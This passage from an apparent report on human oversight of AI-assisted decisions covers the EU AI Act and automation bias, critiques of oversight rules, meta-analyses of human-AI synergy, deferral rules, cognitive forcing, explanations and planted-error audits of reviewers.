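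The Act's division of responsibility also doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider, who controls the interface and instructions, responsible for awareness of the bias. But the bias also depends on workload, time pressure, training and accountability, which the deployer controls. For example, Cigna's monthly scorecards showed medical directors how quickly they cleared PxDx cases, which no software developer could fix. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together, so that deployers also have to act on the causes they control.

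To fine a company because its reviewers were not aware of the bias, a regulator would need evidence from many decisions, since a single mistake proves little. It would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test. But the employer may judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. With so few candidates, interviewing one more woman would also raise the ratio to 100%.

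They conclude that expert testimony on the conditions of review is the only practical form of proof for now. An expert could look at what the reviewers were told, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would work well against a process like PxDx, but would be much less useful for detecting radiologists who look at every scan and still follow a wrong suggestion.

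Another problem is that the Act exempts some systems in otherwise high-risk areas from Article 14 if they pose no significant risk, and providers make that assessment themselves. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But because of automation bias, a system meant only to support a person may still determine what the person decides. A provider could then use the presence of a human reviewer to avoid the rules meant to make that review effective.

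The duty could also lead companies to make reviewers too distrustful of AI. A provider that wants to prove it has dealt with automation bias might design its interface to raise doubts about every output. This would increase the false override rate as well as the catch rate, and some of the harm would fall on people whose correct decisions get overturned. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to trust algorithms too little.

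A company could comply with the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. For example, a bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, but its decisions could still count as automated if the score determines nearly all of them.

### The case against oversight rules

These laws all assume that human review can work if it is real. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. He found that the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and correct its errors.

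Green's more serious charge is that oversight requirements can do harm by protecting institutions more than the people affected. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and the public may then accept a system it would otherwise reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that person, even though they chose the algorithm, the workload and the interface.

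The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar warning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch, 2025). It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Cigna's denial letters carried the names of individual medical directors, although the list behind the denials was company policy.

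Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that research supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then be able to review this justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead. Dane County did part of this when it ran a trial of its bail score, but it expanded the score's use before the results were in.

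This proposal has drawbacks. A trial takes time, during which the agency continues with its existing process, which may be worse. Where the selective labels problem applies, even a good trial may not show which decisions were right. And if the rule required strong evidence only for systems with algorithms, careless human decisions could avoid being compared with the alternatives. Still, the evidence on reviewers is discouraging enough that an agency can't reasonably assume its own will be an exception, and a test with planted errors takes far fewer resources than a trial.

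### Reasons for review besides catching errors

Some defenders of human review support it for reasons besides the share of errors it catches. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that a person in the process can serve several purposes, including correcting errors, treating those affected with dignity, and giving them someone to hold responsible.

The right to be heard is the strongest example. Van Terheyden could explain why he needed the test, and the independent reviewer could take this into account. Unlike the first doctor, the reviewer had the medical record and did not work for Cigna. The review also brought in new information, which made it closer to answering a question than to checking an output. People may reasonably want such a hearing even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes on average, because it could still be wrong about their case.

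Accountability also needs a person who can answer for the decision. California requires insurers to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. This is useful if that professional has read the file and can change the outcome. Otherwise, the professional is what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

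However, a right to contest a decision can't replace checking it beforehand, because so few people appeal. If 5% of patients appeal, and those with wrong denials are no more likely to appeal than others, 95% of wrong denials will stand even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Patients with good cases probably appeal more often, but those who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights may not.

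The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions for effective oversight include sufficient time, fair working conditions, training, explainable decisions, a clear interface, and operators with the right expertise and intentions. PxDx failed these conditions because its doctors had too little time, however good they were. The Supervisor also warns against using operators to take responsibility for system failures, and recommends audits, checks of sampled decisions and feedback from the people affected.

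But most of these conditions describe what goes into a review, and an organisation could meet them without preventing many errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, and a longer deadline would not have revealed the bias, which was invisible in any single case. The TechDispatch defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An insurer could test for that by having independent doctors check a random sample of signed denials, including ones no patient had appealed, against the full medical records.

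## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

If an insurer had independent doctors recheck its signed denials, it would learn how often its software and medical directors were wrong together. To judge whether combining them was worthwhile, it would also need to know how each would have done alone. Researchers therefore distinguish augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone.

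Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that produced both results. Participants did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but a person and the AI together beat either alone only on the bird task. With the hotel reviews, participants would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Participants were right about the hotel reviews 55% of the time, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

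If the law requires a person to decide, augmentation (the person decides better with the AI than without it) is enough to justify using the AI. If the AI could decide alone, an employer also needs to know whether the person and the AI together decide better than the AI does by itself.

### What hundreds of experiments show

Experiments measure performance in different ways, such as diagnostic accuracy or the quality of an essay. To pool them, researchers convert each result to a common scale, often Hedges' *g*:

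*g* = *J* × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If doctors average 70 points on a test without AI and 75 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average doctor with AI does better than about 69% of doctors without it. To test for synergy, researchers instead compare the average score with AI to the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher.

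Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Relative ability mattered most. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better partner at choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They may have done better at creating content (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance.

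The same researchers now have AI agents find new studies of generative AI, extract the numbers and update the analysis automatically. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report these results from October 2026, based on 420 papers:

| People with AI, compared with | Results | *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the person or the AI alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

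Generative AI has therefore not changed the overall pattern. But the evidence on synergy comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The studies that did may not be typical. Without eight outlying experiments, the gap shrinks to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly too strict, because the better partner's score can be partly due to chance.

Results varied widely. More than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between studies, so the average can't predict what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

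#### Relative ability and division of labour

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that was better than they were. This is consistent with the 2024 finding on synergy, because a stronger AI helps people more but is also harder for the person and AI together to beat.

Augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Clarifying questions also divide the work, but the analysis doesn't report on them separately.

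Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. They tested many factors one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the factors overlap. For example, studies that divided the work may also have used more suitable tasks.

The automated process could have introduced errors too. An AI model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. But with a sample of only 30, the extracted data could still be wrong for as many as 10% of all papers. Small studies also tended to report larger benefits for people, so the 0.53 may be too high.

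### Deferral: deciding who decides

An organisation can also divide the work by case, using a rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the AI decide the rest. This is called deferral, or algorithmic triage among computer scientists. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to calculate such a rule and tested it on fact-checking. The figures here come from the August 2026 version.

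In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20.

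Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

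People helped most when the AI was unsure. When it was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer, so they gave it too little weight.

#### Overconfidence and reduced effort

The main reason was overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In a simple model of their judgements, participants raised the odds from their own evidence to the power of 1.6 and the odds from the AI to the power of 0.8. Both powers should be about 1, so participants gave too much weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's.

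Suppose a statement starts out equally likely to be true or false. The AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and the participant's own search favours "false" by 2 to 1. The odds should then be 2 to 1 that the statement is true. But the participant underweights the AI's evidence, treating it as about 3 to 1 (4^0.8), and overweights their own, treating it as about 3 to 1 as well (2^1.6), so they end up undecided.

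Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight given to the AI's estimate would add only 0.1 points. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, doctors weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI far too little weight. Professionals may know their own abilities better and distrust outside advice more, which could explain the difference, but neither experiment tested this.

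Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. This did little harm overall, and mainly on statements the AI rated as very likely false, where the accuracy of people's own evidence fell by an estimated 2.7 percentage points.

#### Calculating the rule

Let *x* be the AI's estimate that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the accuracy of people who see that estimate. The rule is:

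let the AI decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*); otherwise, ask a person

In this experiment, people did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, so the rule sends them those statements. An organisation can estimate *V*(*x*) from past decisions in which people saw the AI's estimate. It can then use *V*(*x*) and the frequency of each estimate to predict the accuracy of many possible rules without testing each one. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, not on how the organisation selects the cases.

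Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule and four alternatives on about 2,000 new participants in September 2024. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with the AI's estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide with one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
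| AI decides alone | 73.3% | none |
| Deferral, people don't see the AI's estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Deferral, people see the AI's estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Showing people the AI's estimate for every statement produced better results than people working alone, but not better than the AI alone (augmentation without synergy). Deferral, in which the AI passes some statements to people, did better than either alone (synergy). It beat the AI by 1.6 percentage points and took less than half as much human time as having people decide every statement.

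Nearly all of this gain came from choosing who should decide. Showing people the AI's estimates for the deferred statements added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Those estimates were all fairly close to 50%, so people could learn little from them. Even a statistical formula that combined the AI's estimates and people's answers in the best possible way would have reached only 75.3%.

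In terms of the earlier error formula, deferral gives people the cases where the AI's error rate is highest. The AI was wrong on between 31% and 50% of the deferred statements, so people had many errors to correct and relatively few correct answers to spoil.

#### What happens with a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best rule would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people decided every statement after seeing the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

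These are predictions, and they assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The answer key was also sometimes wrong. When the researchers checked 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, they blamed 12 on wrong or ambiguous labels.

The participants were also amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement. Specialists, or people with information the AI lacks, could improve more cases. The calculation gives all errors the same weight.

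#### Confidence that separates right from wrong

Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which cases an AI should defer to a person. If the AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which cases to send.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. If an AI is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, the best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 80% accuracy. Another AI is right only 75% of the time, but it is 95% accurate on the half of cases where it is confident and 55% accurate on the rest. If the person follows this AI when it is confident and decides the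 other cases themselves, joint accuracy is (95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5%.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people who had to identify the most common colour among moving dots. More informative confidence scores improved their decisions. But if the person is only guessing, the scores can't help, and following the more accurate AI is always better.

### Making people decide first

Deferral isn't always possible, because a law or contract may require a person to decide every case. Designers have therefore tried to make reviewers think before they accept the AI's answer, using measures that psychologists call cognitive forcing.

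In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click to see it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence, or worked without AI.

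These are the results for choosing which ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but barely changed their overall accuracy. Their accuracy when the AI was right must therefore have fallen, from about 72% to 67% on these figures. The measures seem to have worked partly by making people more willing to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Both groups still did worse than the AI alone.

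The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, these designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, who got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time instead of 2%. For the others, the change from 3% to 6% was not significant.

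Human review also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 invoices adds more than eight hours, and a person who has to decide before seeing the AI's answer does all the work the AI was supposed to save.

#### Later tests

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found mixed results for having people decide before seeing the AI's answer. When people assessed a defendant's guilt, those who saw the AI's view first were more likely to agree with it if it was wrong. But in a study of doctors, seeing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy, even though the AI's wrong answers also influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own diagnosis, and if the AI agreed with them, they sometimes trusted it too much later.

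More recent evidence is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. None of the three forcing measures tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies that found forcing can worsen automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and reduce their performance. An organisation that wants reviewers to decide first should therefore test the procedure on its own cases.

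### Explanations that make checking easier

Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining an AI's answers often makes the system more acceptable without improving accuracy or reducing automation bias. Many developers had expected explanations to help reviewers catch more errors. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas helped when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Other studies found that complicated explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones could be especially misleading.

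In a more encouraging set of five experiments, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem. For the accountant, a link to the matching purchase order would be a useful explanation, because comparing two amounts takes seconds. A paragraph about how the payment "fits the supplier's usual pattern" would give them nothing specific to check.

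#### Why explanations can raise accuracy anyway

The 2026 meta-analysis found greater augmentation when the AI gave an explanation. This does not necessarily contradict Romeo and Conti's review, because augmentation counts all decisions, while automation bias concerns those where the AI is wrong. An explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, can improve total accuracy if the AI is usually right.

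Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the reviewer always corrects the wrong answers they reject. All numbers are invented.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong AI answers corrected | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| **Correct final answers** | **76** | **79** |

With the explanation, the reviewer catches half as many of the AI's errors, but the final result improves because the reviewer also changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones. There is still no synergy, since the AI alone would get 80 right. The meta-analysis likewise found that explanations were linked to augmentation but not to synergy.

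This may not be the whole reason for the difference. The 2026 analysis covers generative AI, whose explanations may be more useful than those in many of the older studies. Its finding on explanations is also exploratory. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference.

Telling people that the AI can make mistakes may help more than explaining each answer. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Participants who were told about possible errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. Stressing participants' responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

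### Planted errors to keep reviewers alert

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's catch rate, and they might also raise it by giving the reviewer something to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes planting faults in AI-written software and tracking how many its reviewers catch over time. Reviewers would also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and regularly practise without the AI. The proposal is based partly on evidence that experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently reliable and recovered when its reliability varied. The paper doesn't test the proposal, so it doesn't show how much planted errors would improve the catch rate.

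They also have to resemble the AI's real errors. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers miss each kind:

ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on planted errors

If the accountant misses 30% of planted errors but 60% of the AI's own errors, the ratio is 2, and the test makes the review look much better than it is. This could happen if the planted errors are obvious typing mistakes while the AI's errors look plausible. To calculate the ratio, the company needs some real errors that someone else has found.

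Measuring one person's catch rate takes time. If an accountant reviews 1,000 payments a month and the company plants an error in one of every 200, the accountant will see 60 planted errors in a year. If the accountant catches 18 of them, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 43%. Planting more errors would give a more precise estimate sooner, but it would take more of the accountant's time and could make them distrust correct payments. A company with 20 accountants could instead pool their results from 100 planted errors after one month, though this would show the group's catch rate rather than which accountants needed help.
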